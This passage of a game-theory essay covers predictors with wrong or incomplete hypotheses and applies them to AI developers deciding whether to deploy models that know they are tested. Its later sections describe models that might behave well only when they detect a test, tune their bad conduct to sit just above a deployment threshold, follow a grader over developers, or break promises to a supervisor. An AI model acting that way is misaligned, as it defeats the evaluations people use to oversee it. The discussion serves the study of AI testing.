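Macé's other example of a predictor that might not seem to maximise utility was one that is unaware of a crucial hypothesis. Such a predictor can have clear goals and plenty of data, and be able to work out its best response easily. But the true description of the agent is missing from its hypothesis set, so it best-responds to a false one. An observer who assumes that the predictor knows the agent's policy may attribute the wrong goals to it, or conclude that it has none.

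### Three ways to miss the truth

The predictor may know every action the agent can take but be unable to represent how often the agent takes each one. For example, it might assume that everyone either almost always one-boxes or almost always two-boxes, so none of its hypotheses fits an agent who one-boxes 70% of the time. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, call a hypothesis set misspecified if even its best member stays some positive distance from the truth, however much data comes in.

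The predictor may also be unaware that some action exists. For example, the agent might be able to take the opaque box, leave, and come back for the clear one an hour later. A predictor that has never thought of this has no opinion about how likely it is, which is different from considering it unlikely. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, points out that one can be unaware of both an event and its opposite, but cannot consistently give both probability zero.

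Finally, the predictor may have considered the true hypothesis but given it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If the predictor has ruled out a policy this way, it behaves as if it couldn't represent that policy. If it has ruled out an action and then sees the agent take it, Bayes' rule is undefined, and the predictor has to form a new belief some other way.

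Being unaware of something and giving it probability zero look alike until there is a surprise. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) shows the difference with an example. A decision-maker must choose policy 0 or policy 1 on the advice of an expert, who knows whether the world is in state 0 or state 1. Both lose 1 if the policy doesn't match the state, and the expert loses a further 10 by giving false advice. The decision-maker is sure the state is 0, and the expert recommends policy 1.

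If she had considered state 1 and given it probability zero, she reasons that the expert would never pay 10 to mislead her, so the state must be 1 after all, and she follows the advice. If she had never thought of state 1, she can't imagine anything that would make the advice honest, so she concludes that the expert is behaving irrationally and sticks with policy 0. In a Newcomb-like problem, a costly signal from the agent may therefore correct a predictor that has dismissed a possibility, but a predictor that has never conceived of that possibility may take the signal for a blunder.

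### A utility function that fits but is wrong

Suppose the predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and has a long record of choices made under the agent's policy. It can hold only two hypotheses, that the agent one-boxes 20% of the time or that the agent one-boxes 99% of the time, and it adopts whichever fits the record better.

To compare the fits, take the average logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis gave to the choices in the record. If the agent one-boxed in a share x of them, the averages are

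20% hypothesis: x ln 0.2 + (1 − x) ln 0.8,

99% hypothesis: x ln 0.99 + (1 − x) ln 0.01.

The 99% hypothesis fits better if x ln(0.99/0.2) is greater than (1 − x) ln(0.8/0.01). This simplifies to 1.599x > 4.382(1 − x), or x above about 0.733. The threshold is this high because each two-boxing choice is 80 times as likely under the 20% hypothesis, while each one-boxing choice is only about 5 times as likely under the 99% hypothesis.

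The predictor fills the box if it believes 99% and leaves it empty if it believes 20%. So it fills the box only if x is at least about 0.733, whereas a predictor that had the same goals but knew x would use a threshold of 0.5.

A threshold rule always passes the test in Step 2. An observer who applies that step's recipe assigns the predictor a payoff of 0.267 for a correct fill and −0.733 for a wrong one, and infers that it weights wrong fills about 2.7 times as heavily as correct ones. In fact it weights them equally. With two actions, the test can never expose a bad hypothesis set of this kind, because the best-fitting rate never falls as x rises, and the predictor therefore switches at most once, from leaving the box empty to filling it.

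More data makes this predictor more confident without making it more accurate. If it starts out undecided between one-boxing rates of 99% and 20%, and the agent one-boxes in 80 of 100 cases, it ends up favouring 99% by odds of about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

The agent can safely use the fitted utility function as long as nothing changes. At x = 0.74 it finds a full box and averages $1,000,260. If the record contains only a thousand choices, an agent at 0.74 will fall short of the threshold by chance about three times in ten, so x = 0.8 is safer and costs only $60. An agent that knows the predictor's real goals but assumes the predictor's beliefs are correct chooses x = 0.51, finds the box empty and averages $490.

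The predictor benefits from its wrong hypotheses. If it knew x, the agent would choose x = 0.5 and the predictor would be right half the time. With the two wrong hypotheses, it is right about 73% of the time, because the agent has to one-box more often to get the box filled. The predictor in Step 3 gained in the same way by pretending to have a demanding threshold, but it had a reason to drop the pretence when unobserved. A predictor that sincerely holds the wrong beliefs will act on them even then. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies when wrong models can persist in a society, based on the actual payoffs people with different models get from interacting. This predictor is a small example of how a wrong model might persist.

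### A rule that no utility function fits

With three actions, wrong beliefs can produce a rule that no utility function fits. Suppose the agent can take the opaque box at once, take it after a pause, or take both boxes. The predictor can hold three hypotheses, which give these actions, in order, the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The predictor's utility is +1 if it fills the opaque box and the agent takes only that box, −1 if it fills the box and the agent takes both, and 0 if it leaves the box empty.

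Each hypothesis gives 0.8 to one action and 0.1 to each of the others. If the favoured action makes up a share xᵢ of the record, the average log-probability is

xᵢ ln 0.8 + (1 − xᵢ) ln 0.1 = ln 0.1 + xᵢ ln 8.

This is highest for the action the agent takes most often, so the predictor adopts the hypothesis that favours that action. The table applies this to three policies.

| Agent's policy | Best-fitting hypothesis | What filling seems to be worth | Response | What filling is really worth |
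|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Fills the box | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Fills the box | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.6 | Leaves it empty | 0.2 |

The policy in the last row is the midpoint of the other two, so the policies that get the box filled don't form a convex set. The rule therefore fails the test in Step 2, and only total indifference would fit it.

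The predictor has simple goals and pursues them without error, yet it fails the test because two of its hypotheses lead to the same response. Each hypothesis is the best fit over a convex region, because its average log-probability is linear in the agent's probabilities. If each hypothesis had its own response, a utility function would fit the predictor's responses. But the predictor fills the box under either of the first two hypotheses, and the union of two convex regions need not be convex.

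In all three rows the agent takes only the opaque box 60% of the time, and a predictor that knew this would always fill that box. Pausing doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, but it affects what the predictor believes. The agent averages $1,000,400 if it mostly pauses or mostly doesn't pause when it one-boxes, but $400 if it splits its one-boxing evenly between the two.

### Best responses to the closest wrong model

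Economists have a solution concept for players like these two predictors. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, separate the objective game, which describes what really happens, from each player's subjective model, which is the set of hypotheses that the player considers possible. They measure the distance of a hypothesis θ from the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

K(θ) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/Q_θ(y)).

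The sum runs over everything the player might observe. Q(y) is the true probability of observation y given how everyone plays, and Q_θ(y) is its probability under θ. If these probabilities depend on the player's own action, the divergence weights each action by how often the player takes it. The hypothesis with the smallest divergence fits a long record best, as in the two examples above.

A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each player's policy is a best response given a belief that puts weight only on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Nash equilibrium also requires best responses, but the beliefs must be correct. The objective game and the payoffs are the same in both.

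In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so her feedback has no effect. But she assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus some effect of her feedback, plus chance. Students usually improve after a bad performance and do worse after a good one, because extreme results are rare. She mostly criticises bad performances and praises good ones, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm.

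She also incurs a penalty for dishonest feedback, proportional to how far the performance was from average. If the penalty is twice that distance, the equations give an equilibrium in which she criticises every performance up to 0.88 standard deviations above average. That is about 81% of performances, when she ought to criticise half. However many more students she teaches, she will go on believing that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43.

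Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players who learn in this way settle into a pattern of behaviour, that pattern is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Each player assumes that the others' behaviour is stable and ignores how its own actions affect what the others do later, so the concept is a poor guide to an agent that one-boxes for years to build a record and then takes both boxes when the stakes are highest. Esponda and Pouzo also require, roughly speaking, that the hypotheses give some probability to everything that can happen. If every hypothesis excludes an action that the agent then takes, every divergence is infinite and no hypothesis is closest, so analysing an action that the predictor has never conceived of requires a different tool.

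A wrong model can also be harmless. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies players who are affected by their neighbours in a network but don't know its structure. If each player treats the neighbours' combined effect as a constant, they all learn the right constants and reach the same outcome as fully informed players would. Players who pay attention to only some of the neighbours that matter reach a different outcome.

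Zhu and Han then add a leader who steers such players by slightly distorting what they observe, without changing their incentives. The predictor with the two hypotheses would be easy to steer this way. If the agent one-boxed in 720 of 1,000 recorded cases, changing 13 entries would be enough to make the predictor fill the box.

Players in a Berk–Nash equilibrium never suspect that their whole set of hypotheses might be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) defines an equilibrium for players who do. Such a player might judge each response by its worst average over all possible rates of one-boxing, after adding a penalty that grows with a rate's divergence from the best-fitting hypothesis. If a predictor of this kind has settled on 99% and the penalty is 0.2 times the divergence, it values filling the box at 0.82 rather than 0.99. It would therefore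 abstain if abstaining guaranteed a score of 0.9, whereas a predictor that trusted its hypotheses would fill the box.

### Players who see different games

A game with unawareness has several trees of possible moves, instead of one tree that every player knows. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, start with the modeller's game, which describes what can really happen. For each point where a player moves, they specify which game that player believes it is playing. A player needs a separate policy, called a local strategy, for each game it might believe it is playing. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, every local strategy is a best response to the others within the game the player believes it is playing when it uses that strategy.

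In their main example, A moves first and can go down, which gives both players 1, or across, which lets B move. B can then go down, for 2 to A and 3 to B, or across, for 0 to A and 2 to B. Both players know all of these moves, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has never thought of going down. An unaware B would go across. If A expects an aware B to go down, going across is worth 2(1 − p) to A, which is more than 1 only if p is below one half. When p is higher, A goes down and they get 1 each. A's doubt about what B has thought of costs A 1 and B 2, although B has thought of everything. (There is another equilibrium in which A goes down whatever p is, because A expects even an aware B to go across.)

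Both players still have payoffs and best-respond, and the order of moves is unchanged. Only a shared picture of the game is missing. A leader-follower analysis can therefore still be used, but the leader must work out the follower's response from the game tree the follower has in mind.

A single set of possible situations, which game theorists use to describe uncertainty, can't describe the predictor's unawareness, so it can't replace the extra trees. Schipper gives a short proof by Dekel and colleagues. Suppose the predictor is unaware of an event E. Nobody ever knows of a specific event that they are unaware of it, so the statement "the predictor doesn't know that it is unaware of E" is true in every situation. The standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every situation, so the predictor must know this statement. But a predictor unaware of E is also unaware of being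 unaware of E, and so it doesn't know the statement, which is a contradiction.

Game theorists disagree about how to solve these games. Heifetz and colleagues doubt that equilibrium makes sense, because every increase in awareness is a shock, and players are unlikely to have a convention or agreement about how to continue after one. They require only that each player's choices be best responses to some belief that makes as much sense as possible of what the others have done. Halpern and Rêgo accept that a player can't prepare for a change in its own picture of the game, but they require equilibrium within each picture. The weaker requirement of Heifetz and colleagues seems better for an agent that meets a predictor once and might surprise it.

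An agent that plans to exploit a predictor's unawareness also has to be right about what the predictor is unaware of. Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* (2020) defines a game with unawareness as a collection of standard games, one for each player's view and one for each view of another player's view. In one of its examples, Alice wrongly believes that Bob doesn't know about her third action. In the table, Alice's payoff comes before Bob's.

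| | Bob plays b₁ | Bob plays b₂ | Bob plays b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a₁** | 0; 2 | 3; 3 | 0; 2 |
| **Alice plays a₂** | 2; 2 | 2; 1 | 2; 1 |
| **Alice plays a₃ (secret)** | 1; 0 | 4; 0 | 0; 1 |

Without the third row, a₁ and b₂ form an equilibrium that gives both players 3. Alice thinks Bob hasn't heard of a₃, so she expects him to play b₂ and switches to a₃ to get 4. But Bob has heard of a₃ and knows that Alice thinks he hasn't, so he predicts her move and plays b₃. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. If each had known what the other knew, they would have played the full game's only equilibrium, a₂ and b₁, and got 2 each.

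### What the agent can no longer rely on

A commitment influences a follower only if the follower can conceive of it. Suppose the agent binds itself to one-boxing by signing a contract under which a lawyer will hand over only the opaque box. If the predictor has never heard of such contracts and goes by the agent's past choices, an agent with a history of two-boxing will find the box empty and get nothing. Without the contract, it would have taken both boxes and got $1,000. The contract can help only by changing something the predictor takes into account, for example by giving the agent a record of one-boxing.

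The predictor's response can change abruptly when it notices a new possibility. One example is the agent who can come back later for the clear box. In 100 recorded cases, the agent took only the opaque box 45 times, took it and came back for the clear one 35 times, and took both at once 20 times. A predictor unaware of the second visits counts 80 cases of one-boxing and fills the opaque box, so the agent averages $1,000,550. Once told about the second visits, the predictor sees that the agent ended up with both boxes in 55 of the 100 cases. It then leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent's average falls to $550 even though its policy hasn't changed.

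Li argues that this kind of reversal distinguishes unawareness from zero-probability beliefs. Her example is a colour-blind man who bets on balls from an urn without knowing that some are red. If red balls look black to him, he has been counting them as black, and learning about them changes his odds on black against white. Ordinary new information that doesn't bear on a set of events leaves their relative odds unchanged.

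The agent can't expect a longer record of familiar choices to prompt such a discovery. *Dynamic awareness and zero probability beliefs* (Quiggin, 2016) shows that if people are unaware of exactly the events to which a Bayesian model gives probability zero, their awareness can change only after such an event has happened. In practice, someone may also tell them about one.

Payoffs inferred from a predictor's record can be badly misleading once the predictor's hypothesis set grows. The next table shows how the earlier predictor, whose payoff depends only on accuracy, changes its behaviour if it learns to consider one more rate of one-boxing.

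| Rates the predictor can believe | It fills the box if x is above | Apparent cost of a wrong fill, if a right fill gains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 99% | 0.733 | 2.7 |
| 20%, 40%, 99% | 0.819 | 4.5 |
| 20%, 60%, 99% | 0.387 | 0.6 |
| Any rate | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that had settled on x = 0.74 would find the box empty after the predictor learned to consider 40%. The 40% hypothesis is also wrong, but it fits the record better than 99% does, and it leads to a worse response. If the predictor learned to consider 60% instead, the agent could lower x to 0.39 and still find the box full. An observer who assumed the predictor's beliefs were correct would think it had become stricter in the first case and reckless in the second.

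### Recognising a missing hypothesis

Errors from too little data shrink as the record grows, and random errors average out, but errors from a missing hypothesis persist. Suppose the agent one-boxes 80% of the time and someone pays the predictor for an honest forecast, as in Step 2. A predictor that can consider every rate will typically be about 4 percentage points off after 100 choices and about 0.1 points off after 100,000. The predictor with the two hypotheses forecasts 99% both times, which is 19 points off.

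These errors also cluster. A predictor that makes random mistakes, like the softmax responder in Step 5, errs mostly near x = 0.5, and equally often on both sides. The predictor with the two hypotheses responds wrongly for x between 0.5 and 0.733 and nowhere else. In the example with three actions, the errors occur where the agent divides its one-boxing between acting at once and pausing. It is worth sorting a predictor's failures by details that shouldn't matter to it, such as timing, wording or the order of events, because a detail of this kind may separate two things that the predictor treats as one, or that it treats as unrelated when they belong together. (An agent that can compute the predictor's output, as in Step 3, can look for such details by trying out policies on it.)

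Unusual payoffs can also produce a cluster, so a cluster alone isn't proof. The threshold of 0.733 might belong to a well-informed predictor for which wrongly filling the box is 2.7 times as bad as wrongly leaving it empty. A bonus for filling the box can distinguish the two predictors. With a bonus of 0.5, the well-informed predictor lowers its threshold to about 0.60. The predictor with two hypotheses keeps its threshold at 0.733, because filling is still worse if the agent one-boxes 20% of the time and better if it does so 99% of the time. Once the bonus exceeds 0.6, this predictor fills every box, so someone who tested only small bonuses would wrongly conclude that it was a machine that doesn't respond to payoffs.

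Another test is to tell the predictor that some agents one-box 60% of the time. If it then starts filling the box at x = 0.5, it had left the box empty because its hypotheses didn't include such agents. A well-informed predictor with the stricter payoffs already knows about them and would still leave the box empty, as would a machine with a fixed threshold.

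## Using the steps on AI systems that know they are predicted

An AI developer tests a model, predicts how it will behave in use, and decides whether to deploy it. The model may know this, because developers write publicly about their tests and much of that writing ends up in training data. This is a Newcomb-like problem in which the model is the agent, the developer is the predictor, and deployment takes the place of the full box.

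Let x be the share of uses in which the model behaves well. Suppose the developer gains 1 whenever a deployed model behaves well, loses 19 whenever it behaves badly, and gets 0 if it keeps the model back. Deploying is then worth

x − 19(1 − x) = 20x − 19

per use, so the developer deploys if it expects good conduct at least 95% of the time. A model with nothing to gain from bad conduct would behave well whatever the developer did. The harder case is a model that benefits both from being in use and from some bad conduct, and the examples below assume one.

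### What the developer responds to

Each test samples a model's conduct, so a developer can use the results to estimate x. A developer that starts out thinking every value of x is equally likely needs 18 good results in a row to raise its estimate of x to 95%. If one test goes badly, the developer needs 38 tests in total, and if two do, it needs 58. A model whose x is exactly 95% passes all of the first 18 tests about 40% of the time.

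Examining a model's internals would come closer to reading its policy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a monitor that Anthropic ran on the internal activations of its model Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Such a monitor still samples episodes, so it doesn't reveal x. But it can show what a choice depended on, which helps in judging how the model would behave in untested situations.

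Part of a developer's response may not depend on conduct. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic decides which protections against chemical and biological misuse the model needs by assessing what it can do, and partly by comparing it with another model, Claude Mythos 5. Two models with the same x but different abilities could therefore get different treatment. A leader-follower game over x is the wrong way to model that part of the decision, as it was for the predictor in Step 1 that went by people's backgrounds.

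When the response does depend on conduct, we can use the rule to estimate the stakes. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant it plans to use 10,000 times, and deploys it only if it produces no insecure code in any test. Under the flat prior above, that rule is consistent with a bad use being between 500 and 1,001 times as bad for the company as a good use is good. A developer with stakes of 19 to 1 would accept up to 49 failures in 1,000 tests.

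The stricter rule has another explanation, which is the one in the example. The company thinks the assistant is either aligned, and so trying to behave well, or misaligned, and it takes a single failure as proof of misalignment. As in Step 6, an observer who doesn't know the hypotheses can't infer the stakes from the rule.

### Follower, rule-setter or fixed procedure

A developer that waits for a model's results and then does whatever seems best given those results is a follower. If the developer can read x, a model that gains from bad conduct does best at x = 0.95, where deployment is worth nothing to the developer. A developer that could commit to deploying only at x = 0.99 or above would get a model at 0.99 and gain 0.8 per use. But it would have to turn away a model at 0.97, even though deploying that model would gain it 0.4.

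Published policies are commitments of this sort. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company commits to evaluating its models against them and publishing the findings. The commitment is believable because ignoring the thresholds would do some harm to the company's reputation.

But someone still has to judge, case by case, whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and treats Opus 5 as if it did. It concluded that Opus 5 doesn't pass the higher one after weighing automated tests against other evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the decision about the higher threshold much less clear for those models than for earlier ones. So the company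 looks like a rule-setter in defining the thresholds but like a follower in judging which models have crossed them.

Automated filters are a different case. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, an older model takes over the request. Such a classifier does not weigh options, and it would respond the same way if the stakes doubled.

Treating a filter as a fixed rule works only in the short run, because the people who maintain it have goals. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it because it had changed how one of the new filters behaved. Opus 5 came out the following month with the same filters, except that they allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Someone planning for today's requests can rely on how the filter has behaved so far, but over several months the company's reasons for the filter matter more.

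One way to classify an overseer is to ask whether it would make an exception for a model that narrowly missed the deployment threshold. A follower would do so whenever deploying the model looked worthwhile. A rule-setter would do so only if it thought the exception was worth the damage to its rule, and a filter can't make exceptions.

### Why a sharp threshold rewards conduct just above it

Suppose each use is worth 1 to the model and each bad act adds k. If the developer reads x and deploys the model only when x is at least 0.95, the model's best policy is x = 0.95, however small k is. With a higher x, the model would lose some k without being deployed any more often.

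Now let the developer respond by degrees. It gives the model none of the available uses at x = 0.9, all of them at x = 1, and a proportionate share in between. The model's payoff is

10(x − 0.9)(1 + k(1 − x)).

This is highest at x = 1 unless k is more than 10, that is, unless a bad act adds more than ten times what being in use is worth. At k = 20 the best policy is x = 0.975, and the best x never falls below 0.95, however large k is.

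Under the graded response, a model at 0.97 gets only 70% of the uses, although the developer would profit from all of them. A developer with the stakes above would be tempted to hand over the rest, because its payoff is linear in x and an all-or-nothing choice is therefore always a best response. To keep to the graded scale, it would have to commit in advance or have different stakes, like the predictor in Step 2 that loses the square of its error.

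Relying on tests also blurs the threshold. If the developer can't read x and deploys after 18 clean tests, the chance of deployment is x¹⁸, and the model does best by always behaving well unless k is more than 18. A developer that only samples conduct can therefore have a better-behaved model than one that knows x exactly and responds to it as a follower. This assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in use.

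### Costs, slack and the hypothesis that is missing

Testing is expensive, so a developer that is already confident has little reason to do it. Anthropic may skip high-effort investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The predictor in Step 4 reasons the same way when it doesn't look because it already knows what it would see. This is sensible for any one model, but it makes the amount of scrutiny depend on what the company expected beforehand.

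Evaluators also fail to recognise some of the bad acts they see. If they recognise only half, a model at x = 0.9 appears to be at 0.95, and running more tests makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

It also matters how carefully the developer optimises. At x = 0.96, deploying gains the developer 0.2 on a scale from −19 to 1, and a hurried committee could easily go either way on a difference that small. A model that depended on a favourable decision would then have reason to stay well above the threshold, so a little sloppiness by the developer near the threshold might improve the model's conduct.

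The last check is which hypotheses the developer can consider, and it seems to me the most important of the six in this case. Kovařík and colleagues set out a naive argument for the coding assistant's safety. Suppose the assistant either always behaves well or produces insecure code in a random 1% of tasks, and that the two are equally likely at first. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is the bad kind are below 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument leaves out any assistant that behaves differently when it thinks a task is a test, and no number of clean tests counts against that hypothesis if the developer never considers it.

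### The assumption that tests look real

Models of prediction by simulation usually exclude this hypothesis by assumption. In their 2023 paper on simulation games, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI system either doesn't learn whether it is being simulated or can't act on that knowledge. In Step 1's terms, the test and the real case belong to the same information set, so a single x describes the system's behavior in both.

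The 2025 paper works out what follows for the coding assistant when this holds. A misaligned assistant gets 1 for each insecure piece of code it delivers in use, u for each secure one, and 0 if the company doesn't deploy it. Its best rate of bad conduct is

1 − (1/(1 − u)) × (1,000/1,001),

or zero if this is negative. With u = 0 this is the 1/(n + 1) from Step 1, or about one in a thousand. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it does pass, it goes on to produce about ten vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses. The formula also gives zero as soon as u reaches 1/1,001. An assistant that valued ordinary deployment even a thousandth as much as misbehaving would never misbehave.

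These encouraging results rest entirely on the assumption that the system can't tell tests from use. If it can, and it cares only about what happens in use, its test results are no evidence of how it will behave in use. Kovařík and colleagues find that even an occasional ability to tell the two apart can greatly weaken the evidence, and that in some cases adding tests doesn't help.

They argue more broadly that developers should stop taking the assumption for granted. They point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars carried software written to deceive, which detected a test and switched to a low-emission mode. In another case, the deception arose without anyone designing it. Researchers evolving digital organisms tried to prevent fast replication by checking the rate in particular test episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. It would be odd to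 say the organisms planned this, but that makes no difference to an evaluator, because behavior in the tests no longer indicated behavior elsewhere.

Kovařík and colleagues regard two opposing views of this problem as guesses about methods and systems that don't exist yet. One is that it will be easy to solve, either because developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from reality or because examining a model's internals will expose any deception. The other is that tests are bound to fail against much more capable systems and that improving them creates a false sense of safety. More capable AI should help people build realistic tests, but it should also get better at spotting unrealistic ones, and nobody knows which ability will grow faster. Besides making tests more realistic, a developer can restrict a deployed system to the kinds of input that the tests covered.

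In 2025 they described AI systems' scores on situational awareness benchmarks as non-trivial but not particularly impressive. They also reproduced an early example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered giving wrong answers on purpose, decided that the situation was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of both evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, which the model didn't always put into words. The company also found that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. A model can notice a test without behaving differently, so we need experiments to find out whether its behavior changes.

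### What simple learners do against predictors

The incentives worked out above affect only a system that compares whole policies. Once deployed, a learner that values each action separately gains k from a bad act at any fixed x. By the 2021 result of Bell and colleagues, it therefore can't settle on a policy that gets it deployed, just as it can't settle on one-boxing.

That result assumes that the learner keeps trying every action indefinitely. If it stops exploring, it can get stuck on any policy that always takes the same action, including one-boxing. A learner might therefore end up one-boxing only because it had too little experience of two-boxing.

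Bell and colleagues also tested when learners settle at all. They used a version of Death in Damascus in which the reward is 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo, 0 for meeting him in Damascus and 10 for escaping him. The best policy, and the only one a value learner can settle on, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Their learner chose by the softmax formula, with a temperature that fell as it gained experience. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. They did 20,000 runs for each cooling rate, and 510,000 for each rate in a narrow band where the success curve had an unexplained kink. The learner reliably found the best policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

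In other problems, learners never settle:

- An epsilon-greedy learner, which takes the action that currently looks best apart from occasional random exploration, can't settle in the ordinary Death in Damascus. The only stable policy there is an even split, and this learner never splits evenly.
- Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which an even split is again the only stable policy, but learning pushes a softmax learner away from it. They prove that the learner almost surely never settles.
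- In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does, and the learner gets 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock would guarantee draws. But then paper looks better, so the learner moves on. In five runs, an epsilon-greedy learner kept switching between moves, and the switches took longer and longer to come round. Bell and colleagues conjecture that it never settles, and haven't proved it.

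These results are now five years old and concern very simple learners. Developers mostly train language models by methods that adjust the policy directly, and Bell and colleagues left those methods for later work. They also suggested building learners that estimate the value of a policy as a whole. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent that does something similar, scoring a range of policies and picking the best. With $10 or nothing in the opaque box and $1 in the clear one, the agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the point above which one-boxing pays more on average. However, the experimenters had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test did not cover the harder problem of whether an agent can discover from experience that it faces a predictor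 and then respond well.

### Experiments on language models

Language models' training data includes a good deal about Newcomb's problem, and researchers can ask the models what they would do. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of Newcomb-like questions that tests whether a model can work out what each decision theory recommends and which recommendation it prefers. They found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, credit them with first establishing the trend and note that Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Evidential and functional decision theory agree on nearly all of the questions, so the trend doesn't show which of the two the models favour, and it covers only what models say about puzzles.

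Kundu and colleagues instead studied choices by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Playing against a near-copy of yourself is a Newcomb-like problem because the other player's choice is likely to match yours, as a good prediction would. The experimenters told each model how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and recorded ten decisions at each level.

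When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and never above that. With only ten decisions per level, a rate like 70% could easily be off by 15 points, but the differences between models are much larger.

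The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated because they thought it would benefit them, and concern for the other player's welfare rarely came up. They were less good at checking whether the score was informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, which is like one-boxing when the predictor goes by people's backgrounds, as in Step 1.

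The experiment closest to the deployment case is by Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI. They wanted to know how far a model does what it thinks a grader rewards when that differs from what its users or developers want. Ordinary testing can't answer this, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that shares its developers' aims behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The same difficulty arose in Step 2, where the records fit both a player and a machine, and the remedy was to change the stakes.

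Here the experimenters changed what the model believed about the stakes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and the developer's leadership prefers another, and the second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then favours its grader's supposed style more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader. The test needs a second authority with a different preference because a model told only what the grader likes might reasonably guess that users like it too. It also needs to put the beliefs in through training, since a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

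They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively. It identified all three correctly on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly misjudged the model trained to please users, which they attributed to weak training.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

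Another test examined honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 attempts in each case.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late checkpoint** | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's conduct depends heavily on what it believes about its judge. In the leader-follower picture, the model was supposed to lead by having a policy that the developer reads and responds to. This checkpoint behaves much more like a follower, working out what the overseer rewards and adjusting to it. This supports treating overseers as rule-setters, since such a model will respond to whatever rule it thinks is in force. It also means a developer has no single x to estimate. If a developer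 tested the late checkpoint while it believed honesty was being rewarded, it would keep its promise 91% of the time, but that estimate would be badly wrong once the model's belief changed.
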